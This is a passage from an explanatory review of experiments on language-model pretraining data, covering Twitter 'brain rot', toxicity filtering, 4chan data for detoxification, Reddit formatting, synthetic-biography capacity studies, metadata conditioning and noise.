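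## Experiments with social media, forum and toxic text

Filters often discard informal posts because they don't resemble an encyclopedia or a textbook. This does no harm if such posts make a model worse, but a model may also learn things from them that edited prose leaves out. Researchers have tested this by training models on posts from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and by removing text that contains insults and threats.

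### The "brain rot" experiment

"Brain rot", Oxford's word of the year for 2024, is the mental decline supposedly caused by consuming too much trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They used continual pretraining, which is further next-token training, on four finished chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The training text was drawn from a collection of one million public posts on Twitter (now X).

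They defined junk text in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and were not popular. Under the second, which depended on content, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled a post as junk if it contained, for example, clickbait, a conspiracy theory or boasting about a glamorous life, and as high quality if it was accurate, thoughtful or educational. Three researchers also labeled a sample and agreed with 76% of the model's labels. The second definition also counted very brief posts without much substance as junk, so the two definitions overlap.

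The paper dates the collection to 2010, which is probably a mistake. Until 2017, Twitter limited posts to 140 characters, or about 35 tokens of English, so hardly any post from 2010 could have reached 100 tokens.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The team mixed junk and control posts in five proportions, from no junk to all junk, and trained each model on a mixture for three epochs. Long, unpopular posts were scarce and supplied only 1.22 million tokens, so the team cut the other sets to the same size.
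2. They trained each model for three epochs on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, because training on raw posts weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. The original models went through this step too, which makes the comparison fair.
3. They tested reasoning, the handling of long texts, compliance with harmful requests, and personality.

The best-known results are for Meta's Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, when the model was told to think step by step. As the share of short, popular posts rose from 0 to 100%, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 57.2%. On a task of finding the most common words in a long text, the score fell from 83.7 to 52.3. (The paper's abstract gives the starting points as 74.9 and 84.4, and its tables have the same discrepancy.) Under the second definition of junk, accuracy on the science questions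 fell from 76.6% to 67.7%.

The other three models, all from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost much less. The table shows their accuracy on the same science questions.

| Model | Original model | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Shallow or sensational posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
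| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |

Every model scored lower after training on short, popular posts than after training on the control posts, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But Llama 3 8B lost 15 points, while the other three models lost between 4 and 7. Under the second definition, those three lost less than 3 points, and two of them lost less than 1.

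Xing and colleagues also report that short, popular posts raised scores for "dark traits" on a personality test. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score, out of 100, rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the junk posts and to 39.7 after training on the control posts, so the control posts raised it about half as much as the junk posts did. The two larger Qwen models scored about 2 or less after either kind of post. The result is therefore better evidence about Llama 3 8B than about language models in general.

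### Which property of the posts lowered the scores

The control posts differ from the junk in both length and popularity, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. The team ran further tests on Llama 3 8B that varied one property at a time. The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, also adds two very helpful comparisons: a random sample of posts, and ordinary web pages from C4. The team used the same training procedure for each set.

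| Text used for continual pretraining | Science questions with reasoning | Average of long-context tests | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short posts | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Popular posts | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
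| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on short, popular posts lowered accuracy on the science questions by 20 points relative to the original model, but training on ordinary web pages also lowered it by almost 11. More than half of the 20-point decline could therefore come from the extra training itself. Long tweets lowered accuracy less than the web pages did, which suggests that the score doesn't depend only on the quality of the text.

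On long-context tasks, however, web pages barely lowered the average, while random posts lowered it by 17.5 points and short, popular posts by 23. Length probably explains this, since about half of all posts in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer and give a model no practice with long passages. Long, unpopular posts lowered the average by only about 4 points, which is consistent with this. Selecting short, popular posts as "junk" lowered the average only about 5 points more than choosing posts at random.

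The effect of popularity is harder to explain. Models trained on popular posts, with no limit on length, had the lowest school science score of all. These posts made up 2.84% of the posts in the collection and 2.86% of the tokens, so they were about as long as the average post. They were not unusually repetitive either, as about 5% of the short, popular posts were exact duplicates, compared with 14% of the long, unpopular ones. The short, popular posts scored higher for anger and negative sentiment, but Xing and colleagues present these only as possible causes, so the reason for the low science score remains unclear.

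Small differences between rows in the table mean little, because the paper's results for the same mixtures of posts differ between two tables by about 3 points on the science questions and by as much as 6 on the long-context average.

### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

When the models answered the science questions without reasoning first, the junk posts did much less harm. Llama 3 8B scored 41.6% after training on short, popular posts and 46.2% after training on control posts, a gap of about 5 points, compared with 15 when it reasoned first. Much of the damage seems to affect whether the model works through a problem at all.

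GPT-4o-mini classified the wrong answers. After training on short, popular posts, the model gave 501 wrong answers, 75% of which contained no reasoning. After training on posts that were merely short, it gave 402, only 30% of which contained no reasoning. However, in another count in the same paper, missing reasoning accounts for more than 70% of errors in every model compared, so this failure was common on the test anyway.

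If the model has only learned to answer briefly, it should be possible to reverse this. Xing and colleagues first had the damaged model criticize and revise its own answers, which increased the error rate. They then had it revise using criticism from GPT-4o-mini, and after six rounds it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model. This is only weak evidence that the underlying ability survived, because GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes.

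Xing and colleagues then increased the number of Alpaca examples from 5,000 to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as in the junk posts. At best, the gap to the original model shrank from 23 points to 9 on the long-context tests, but only from 20 to about 17 on the science questions. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web pages helped less. They conclude that the damage is deeply internalized and that existing instruction tuning cannot fix it.

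The remedies tested do not justify so strong a conclusion. Alpaca consists mainly of short answers without worked reasoning, so it is poorly suited to restoring reasoning. The web pages had lowered the science score even in an undamaged model. Training on a few thousand worked solutions to science problems would be a much better test of whether the damage is permanent.

### Whether the result applies to ordinary pretraining

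Llama 3 had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens before it made three passes over 1.22 million tokens of posts, or 3.7 million in total. The posts therefore made up about one in four million of its training tokens, yet they lowered a test score by 15 points relative to the control. So little text seems unlikely to have had this effect if it had been scattered through the original training data. The posts probably mattered so much because they came near the end of training and were the only text the model trained on at that stage.

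The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, had an even larger effect than the choice of posts. With a rate ten times higher, the long-context average was 11.6 after junk posts and only 40.3 after control posts. With a rate ten times lower, the averages were 87.6 and 91.9, but the model also learned less from the posts. Junk did worse than the control at every setting, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings.

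The study's mixed sets come closest to ordinary pretraining. In these, a 20% share of junk did little harm under either definition, but a 50% share of short, popular posts did a lot. When such posts made up 20% of the text, Llama 3 8B scored 71.2% on the science questions, compared with 72.1% with none, and its long-context average didn't change. At 50%, the science score was 69.3%, and the long-context average had fallen from 89.7 to 80.0, more than half of its total decline. Under the second definition, the model did about as well on both measures with 80% junk as with none.

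This fits earlier research on catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text overwrites what a model had learned. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reviews studies that largely prevented forgetting by mixing general pretraining text into later training, a method known as replay. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the numbers a model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. The damage was concentrated in tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. Adjusting how training updates these numbers removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters. A small set of tweets leaves much of the vocabulary unused, so some of the "brain rot" may be forgetting of this kind. Nobody seems to have tried the embedding adjustment on the models from the Twitter experiment.

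Continual pretraining sometimes raises scores. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models further on newer Common Crawl pages, and five of them also improved on questions about earlier events. These questions tested factual knowledge rather than reasoning, so they might not have revealed the kind of damage that web pages did to Llama 3 8B.

The larger Llama 3 70B also lost about 5 points on the science questions after training on short, popular posts, close to the 6 points that the 8-billion-parameter model lost on the same test without step-by-step reasoning. But the 70B run had no control posts, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the junk posts and how much from the extra training.

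Xing and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that they did not try to simulate pretraining from scratch, and that the results may not apply to other platforms such as Reddit. But they argue that a developer updating a model with newly collected text could easily draw much of it from social media. This warning is reasonable. The study is good evidence against training a model only on viral posts in its final stage, but much weaker evidence for removing such posts from a corpus of trillions of tokens. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet.

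### What toxicity filters remove

Developers also filter out toxic text (insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people), mainly to keep models from producing it. Longpre and colleagues measured the other effects of this filtering. They scored C4 pages with the Perspective API, a tool trained on readers' ratings of forum comments, and tested five cut-offs, removing the pages that scored above each one. They also tried an inverse filter that removed the *least* toxic pages. The table gives the percentage change in question-answering scores for models with 1.5 billion parameters, relative to a model trained on all the pages.

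| Text kept | Average | Wikipedia | Web | Biomedical | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 92% | +1.7 | +0.4 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +4.1 |
| Least toxic 98% | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Least toxic 95% | −0.7 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −3.0 | +2.9 |
| Least toxic 86% | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| Least toxic 76% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| Least toxic 61% | −2.7 | −3.8 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −1.3 |

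Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognizing toxic text, which companies need for moderating comments. Models trained with the inverse filter did best on every recognition test. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output afterwards by other methods.

The loss of text probably doesn't explain the drop in question-answering scores, because the quality filter in the same study raised the average score even when it kept only 46% of the pages. The toxicity filter seems to have removed something useful, perhaps because toxic pages are often substantial writing. The most toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as average, and the quality classifier scored toxic documents higher than harmless ones. Filtering for quality also made toxic output more common.

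The team removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile, a collection of training text. Removing books, the most profane and sexually explicit group, lowered the overall measure of toxic output by 6.2%, while removing the social group changed it by only 0.4%. However, much of the drop for books comes from one test on which the change was smaller than the margin of error, and the social group was tiny and contained no Twitter or Reddit posts. Still, toxic language in training text clearly does not come only from social media.

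Soldaini and colleagues found the opposite effect on general benchmarks when they built Dolma. They tested a loose and a strict cut-off for removing sentences that a classifier flagged as hateful or sexual. The strict cut-off removed between 29% and 35% of the text and generally gave better scores, but they chose the loose one because they needed the tokens.

The two teams filtered differently, which may explain the disagreement. Soldaini's team removed single sentences and kept the rest of the page, while Longpre's team removed whole pages. The strict cut-off for Dolma was also very low, at 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it probably removed a lot of text that few readers would call toxic and worked partly as a general quality filter. Soldaini's team also had more text than its test models needed, whereas C4 is so small that Longpre's models had to repeat pages after the stricter filters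 were applied. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same text.

### Adding 4chan posts to make toxic output easier to remove

Companies usually train a pretrained model further to behave well before releasing it, so the finished model's toxicity matters more than the pretrained model's. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether including some toxic text in pretraining makes this further training easier.

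Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept *i* as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means that it shares its direction with another. If toxicity overlaps with, say, a concept for informal speech, suppressing one also suppresses the other. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training text was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as the team added more examples of it.

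They then trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for its abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant at about 20 billion tokens, increased the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points, and trained each model twice. Simple classifiers that detected toxic text from a model's internal activations were on average about 1 percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the model trained only on C4.

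The table compares models trained without 4chan text to models whose training data included 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and the scores run from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method reduces general ability.

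| Method | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
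| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the model considerably more toxic when no correction was applied. But with each correction method, the model became less toxic than the one trained without 4chan text. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up around 10% of the training data, and the benefit shrank at higher shares.

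The advantage is less clear for stronger steering, which did more damage to the model trained with 4chan text. Medium steering of that model and strong steering of the clean one gave almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference training results are more convincing because toxicity fell sharply on both tests with almost no extra loss, and developers also use preference training widely.

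Li, Chen and colleagues also tried to get harmful answers from the models with specially constructed prompts. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the one trained with 4chan text. The test used only 200 prompts, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The experiment did not compare 4chan text with polite forum posts. Text from 4chan is conversational and full of slang as well as toxic, and the models trained on it also had more total training tokens. Adding the same amount of text from a well-moderated forum would help separate these effects. The models were also very small by current standards. A developer with a much larger corpus may already have enough toxic text in an ordinary crawl, even if it makes up far less than 10%.

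The results from 4chan and from toxicity filtering both indicate that a model trained on toxic text is better at recognizing it, but they provide no evidence that such text improves general knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues report a small gain on MMLU with moderate amounts of 4chan data, but models the size of theirs score barely above chance on that test.

### Turning Reddit threads into documents

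A Reddit thread starts with a post, called a submission, and branches into comments and replies to comments. A developer has to turn this tree into plain text. Soldaini and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with models of 1.2 billion parameters:

- Every submission and every comment becomes a separate document.
- The comments in a thread are joined into a dialogue, and the submission remains separate.
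- The submission and all its comments form a single document.

Treating each Reddit post as a separate document gave the best results. This is surprising, because a reply, such as a plumber's explanation of how to fix a dripping tap, often makes little sense without the question. Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting needed to join the posts made the results worse, but they did not test this. Their eight benchmarks use short questions and no conversations, so they could not measure whether a model had learned how people respond to each other.

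The team compared the three methods only with one another, so the experiment doesn't measure how much Reddit adds to a corpus. It also provides little evidence about raw Reddit text, because Dolma's rules exclude short and low-scoring comments, submissions under 400 characters, posts marked as adult, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums.

These rules are consistent with the Twitter study on length but seem to conflict with it on popularity. Dolma's 500-character minimum for comments, roughly 125 tokens, would exclude every short post in the Twitter study and almost every tweet. But Dolma treats votes as a sign of quality, while Xing's team treated popularity as a sign of junk. Both could be right, because the thresholds are far apart. Three votes may be enough to show that a comment is not spam or abuse, while more than 500 interactions may select for jokes, outrage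 and celebrity.

### What informal text may add to edited prose

The best-supported benefit of such text is familiarity with informal language. As the filtering experiments showed, a model trained on educational pages predicts Reddit posts and tweets in African American English worse than one trained on a broader selection. Dolma's lower loss on varied text also suggests this benefit, although Soldaini and colleagues did not measure Reddit's contribution separately.

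There is also narrow evidence from rumor detection on social media. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) describes a model that first trains on Twitter posts and then learns how posts and replies connect. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on one Twitter dataset (from 86.6 to 85.8) and 1.1 points on another (from 89.2 to 88.1). Leaving out the second stage lowered it by 1.6 and 1.9 points. Learning the structure of conversations can therefore help when the task depends on it, even though joined threads did not help Dolma's models on general benchmarks.

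Forums may also contain practical knowledge that isn't written down elsewhere, such as which part of a particular boiler tends to fail or how a medicine's side effects feel. The best web mixtures gave question-and-answer forums a larger share, which is consistent with this, but that format could explain the larger share equally well. None of these experiments tested models on such knowledge. Doing so would require removing forum pages and their copies on other sites from a large corpus, then asking questions whose answers appear only in those pages.

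## Laboratory experiments on noise and source labels

Researchers can almost never find every web page that contains a given fact, so they can rarely tell which text a model learned it from. They can avoid this problem by inventing facts. If a made-up person's birthday appears only in text the researchers wrote, they know where the model learned it and exactly how often the model saw it. Invented facts also can't be worked out from one another, as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out, so a correct answer reflects memory, not reasoning.

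### Counting what a model has learned

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. They picked each sentence from 50 templates and shuffled the order, so the same person's biography almost never appears twice in the same words. Each appearance counts as one exposure.

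The team measured knowledge in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and *n* bits are enough to choose between 2ⁿ. A birth date has 67,200 possible values here (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), or about 16 bits. There are also 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so each person's details come to

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

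The place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. To give credit for partial knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the bits stored per parameter as

R = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P,

where *N* is the number of people, *P* the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible sets of details. The values p₁ and p₂ are the model's total loss on a name and on a person's details. A model that guesses the details at random has p₂ = ln S₀ and gets no bits for them, while a model with perfect recall has p₂ = 0 and gets all 47.6.

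Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to information about each person, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could use this stored knowledge to answer questions about the other half. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used artificial sequences and found a higher limit of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so the exact number depends on the method.

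### How junk text reduced the number of facts learned

Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk. The junk consisted of coherent biographies of 100 million other imaginary people, written from the same templates, and it counted as junk only because the test didn't cover those people. They compare it to the serial number of a random product on a web page. In a second version, the junk described only 1,000 people over and over, like repeated rewordings of the fact that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*.

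The table shows the capacity left for useful facts. Every comparison is with a model trained with 100 exposures and no junk. The last column divides that model's 1 bit per parameter by the reported loss.

| Junk in the training text | Exposures to each useful person | Capacity for useful facts | Approximate bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | baseline | 1 |
| Varied | 100 | 20 times lower | 0.05 |
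| Varied | 300 | 3 times lower | 0.33 |
| Varied | 600 | 1.5 times lower | 0.67 |
| Varied | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | 0.77 |
| Repetitive | 100 | unchanged | 1 |
| Varied, with useful text marked | 100 | 2 times lower | 0.5 |
| Varied, with useful text marked | 300 | unchanged | 1 |

At 100 exposures, varied junk did severe damage but repetitive junk did none. More exposures reversed much of the damage, though comparison with a fixed baseline overstates the recovery. With 1,000 exposures, a model trained without junk stores about 2 bits per parameter, about 2.6 times the 0.77 stored by the model trained with varied junk. Measured against the fixed baseline, the difference is only 1.3 times. The run with 1,000 exposures and varied junk also needed 80 times as many training tokens as the baseline. Poor training settings probably don't explain the losses, because the team tried a wider range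 of learning rates on the runs that did badly.

### Competition for limited capacity

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a knapsack with limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss, so a model best uses its capacity by storing whatever lowers that loss most. Storing a fact lowers the loss more when the fact appears more often in the training data.

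Suppose a model has room for 1,000 facts and its training text contains 800 useful ones, each appearing 100 times. It can store them all. Now add seven times as much junk, which makes 560,000 appearances of junk facts. The outcome depends on how many different facts the junk contains:

- With 10 junk facts that appear 56,000 times each, the model stores those first. It has 990 places left, enough for all 800 useful facts.
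- With 5,600 junk facts that appear 100 times each, 6,400 equally common facts compete for 1,000 places. On average, the model stores only 125 of the useful ones.
- With 560,000 junk facts that appear once each, no junk fact is worth storing in place of a useful one, and the model keeps all 800.

Repetitive junk was harmless because the details of 1,000 people take up only about 48,000 bits, which is very little even for a small model.

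The result for varied junk is harder to explain this way. The details of 100 million people take nearly 5 billion bits, far more than any of the models could hold, but the models saw each person very rarely. With 200,000 useful people and 100 exposures to each, there are 140 million junk biographies, or an average of 1.4 per junk person. Allen-Zhu and Li give the figure as 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven. This is close to the third case, in which an ideal learner would ignore the junk.

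Real training is probably less selective than the knapsack model assumes. Nothing in a biography indicates whether the person will appear again, so the training program adjusts the parameters for every biography, and the adjustments for junk biographies partly undo those for useful ones. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning. That would also explain why more exposures helped so much. If so, junk takes up training updates as well as storage.

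### From invented facts to the real web

Gu and colleagues brought the experiment closer to practice by mixing invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, the educational web dataset, and training models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Recall rose suddenly as the share of biographies increased. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but recalled about 80% of the facts at 40%. Longer training did not make up for a small share. At 20%, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person.

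The competing text in this experiment was good web text, so the effect doesn't require junk. Any text that lowers the loss more per unit of capacity can keep a small model from learning a set of facts. According to the theory that Gu and colleagues propose, a model learns a fact only if the fact's frequency in the training text exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls as the model grows:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1),

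where *M* is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly loss on web text falls with size. They found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. Using page views on Wikipedia as a stand-in for how often a fact appears online, they found that larger models reliably knew less popular facts.

A model can learn more facts from a smaller dataset. When Gu and colleagues removed half of a set of Wikipedia biographies but kept biographies at 10% of the training text, a 410-million-parameter model learned four times as many facts. Each remaining biography appeared twice as often, so more facts appeared often enough for the model to learn them. Adding very short summaries of the same facts to the full set increased the number learned by up to 20 times.

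The dependence on repetition and model size therefore seems to carry over to real text, and facts that appear on only a few pages are the most at risk. The 20-fold figure for the loss does not apply to real text, because an invented biography of a stranger contains nothing that helps a model learn about anybody else, whereas an ordinary low-quality web page still contains grammar, common knowledge and often a second copy of a useful fact. Gu and colleagues also expect the sudden thresholds to be less visible with a mixed source such as Wikipedia, because its facts differ in difficulty and frequency.

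Capacity is also less scarce in a large model. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, while Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion. How often a fact appears probably limits what a model of that size learns more than storage capacity does. The results may also depend on details of the setup. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in the same series, warns that adding junk introduces random effects that can depend heavily on how the rare examples are formatted.

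### Marking useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the harm from varied junk by putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography. At 100 exposures, junk then cut the amount the model stored by a factor of 2 instead of 20. At 300 exposures, the model stored as much as the baseline without junk.

The token had no meaning when training began, and the model received no explicit instruction that it marked good text. But people in marked biographies kept reappearing, so storing their details lowered the loss later, while storing details about people in unmarked biographies almost never did. The model could learn this difference and store details mainly when the token was present. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect in ordinary training text.

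The token in the experiment separated useful text from junk perfectly, which no web address can do. A large forum has expert answers and idle chat under the same address, and many small sites supply only a page or two, too little for a model to learn much about them.

### Web addresses in ordinary pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name before each page. The model could use the name as context but did not have to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the finished model would work on ordinary text. This last stage was essential because a model that had the names throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for standard training.

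With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the method used a third less text and compute. It also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it worked on three web datasets of different quality. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and a 1-point gain is small, but the results are unlikely to be due to chance because they were consistent across model sizes and datasets.

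The evidence that the method increases factual knowledge is weaker. The score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, rose only from 36.1 to 36.3, and most of the average gain came from two other tests. The model also predicted web text no better than the standard model.

Replacing each domain name with a random string of characters worked just as well as the real name, so the meaning of the address doesn't matter. The label only has to mark which pages belong together, as in the experiment with the special token. Using only the ending, such as "org", or naming only the most common sites gave smaller gains. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups of pages deserve more capacity, or may organize the text better without ranking the groups. They did not establish which explanation is right.

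The finished model associated sites with different kinds of answer. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 54.7% with no address before the question, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with 4chan's. A developer could therefore train on text from a dubious site and still steer the model away from imitating it.

Later studies tested other labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as a model given standard training did after 100 billion, while quality scores and topic or format labels made no difference. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, showed that those labels had failed because they were too coarse. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, where a rounded quality score can take only three values. Giving the score to one decimal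 place saved about as many tokens as the web address did. Detailed descriptions of topic and format saved fewer, matching the standard result after 80 billion tokens. Combining the address with the detailed score gave no further benefit.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also do harm. In its experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with labels did worse on short prompts. They had relied on the label to identify the kind of text, and a short prompt without a label contained too little information to identify it.

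### Random noise

Some junk is recognizable without a label, such as the meaningless strings that broken character encoding and faulty web pages produce. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) imitated such junk by adding random tokens to a web dataset of 8 billion tokens, then trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the training text, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. Part of the 1% increase came from having fewer clean tokens in each training step.

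Accuracy hardly changed either. On four text-classification tests, the model trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3%, compared with 71.2% for the model trained without noise. Ru and colleagues report a drop of about 1.5 points with a different kind of noise, made of tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary, but the drop appeared with only one of the two classifiers they used to read the models' output.

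Their explanation assumes that no passage could belong to both the clean text and the noise. After a few meaningless tokens, the model can predict that more will follow, and it can spread its predictions over the whole vocabulary without changing its predictions for normal sentences. Random tokens also contain almost nothing to store. By contrast, the junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones and were full of specific details. When Mohri and colleagues added junk to Common Crawl, shuffled documents similarly impaired small models more than random strings did.

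Random noise can still make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted noise drawn from only five tokens, which resembles real strings such as hash codes more closely than noise drawn from a full vocabulary. In some runs, the loss rose sharply and did not recover. This happened more often in larger and especially deeper models. With 5% noise, a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 35 layers failed in 15% of runs, whereas no run on clean text failed under the same training settings. The models lacked query-key normalization, which stabilizes training, so developers who use it may face less risk.

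A small amount of noise may even help when a developer has to repeat text many times. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) replaced some input tokens with random ones, which makes exact memorization harder. The final loss fell on nine of ten real corpora.

### Plausible errors

A false statement in a well-written article gives a model no such warning. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how models handle contradictory answers by training them on 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. Krestnikov measured the correct answer's share of the probability the model gave to all the answers the experiment could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct answer a 50% share.

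When the errors in the training data were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the time, although smaller models showed no such tendency. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model was no more likely to give the correct answer than the false one. Random mistakes form no pattern, while a consistent false rule can be as easy to learn as the correct one. With one other false rule, correct answers were still more likely, so consistent errors don't always have this effect. The models were tiny and learned only mathematics, but the result suggests that a popular myth repeated in the same form on many sites is more dangerous than scattered mistakes.

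Plausibility has a more complicated effect when the errors are single words. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about 10% of the tokens in ordinary text, either with random tokens or with wrong ones that fit the preceding words. Overall, the two kinds of error did similar damage. Plausible errors did less harm than random ones as prediction targets but more harm as context, because the model learned to rely on them when predicting later words. Excluding the plausible errors from the prediction targets did not reduce the damage, but marking them as unreliable in the input removed about 40% of it. Marking them required knowing exactly where the errors were, and developers working with real web pages don't have that information.

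Quality filters, which mostly score style and subject, would probably miss such errors. Mohri and colleagues agree that false text resembling good text could harm a model, but they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

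## Experiments on the age of text and on text written by AI

Some accurate web pages become wrong over time, such as those that name the current prime minister or the latest version of a program. The quality filters described so far do not check for this. Developers can train on newer text instead, but this text replaces older material, and language models write a growing share of new text.

### Training on crawls from different years

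Longpre and colleagues built four versions of C4 from web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. They tested the models on five tasks with dated examples, two using news articles, two using tweets and one using scientific papers. Before each test they fine-tuned the model on examples from a single period, so they could compare models that differed only in the age of their pretraining text.

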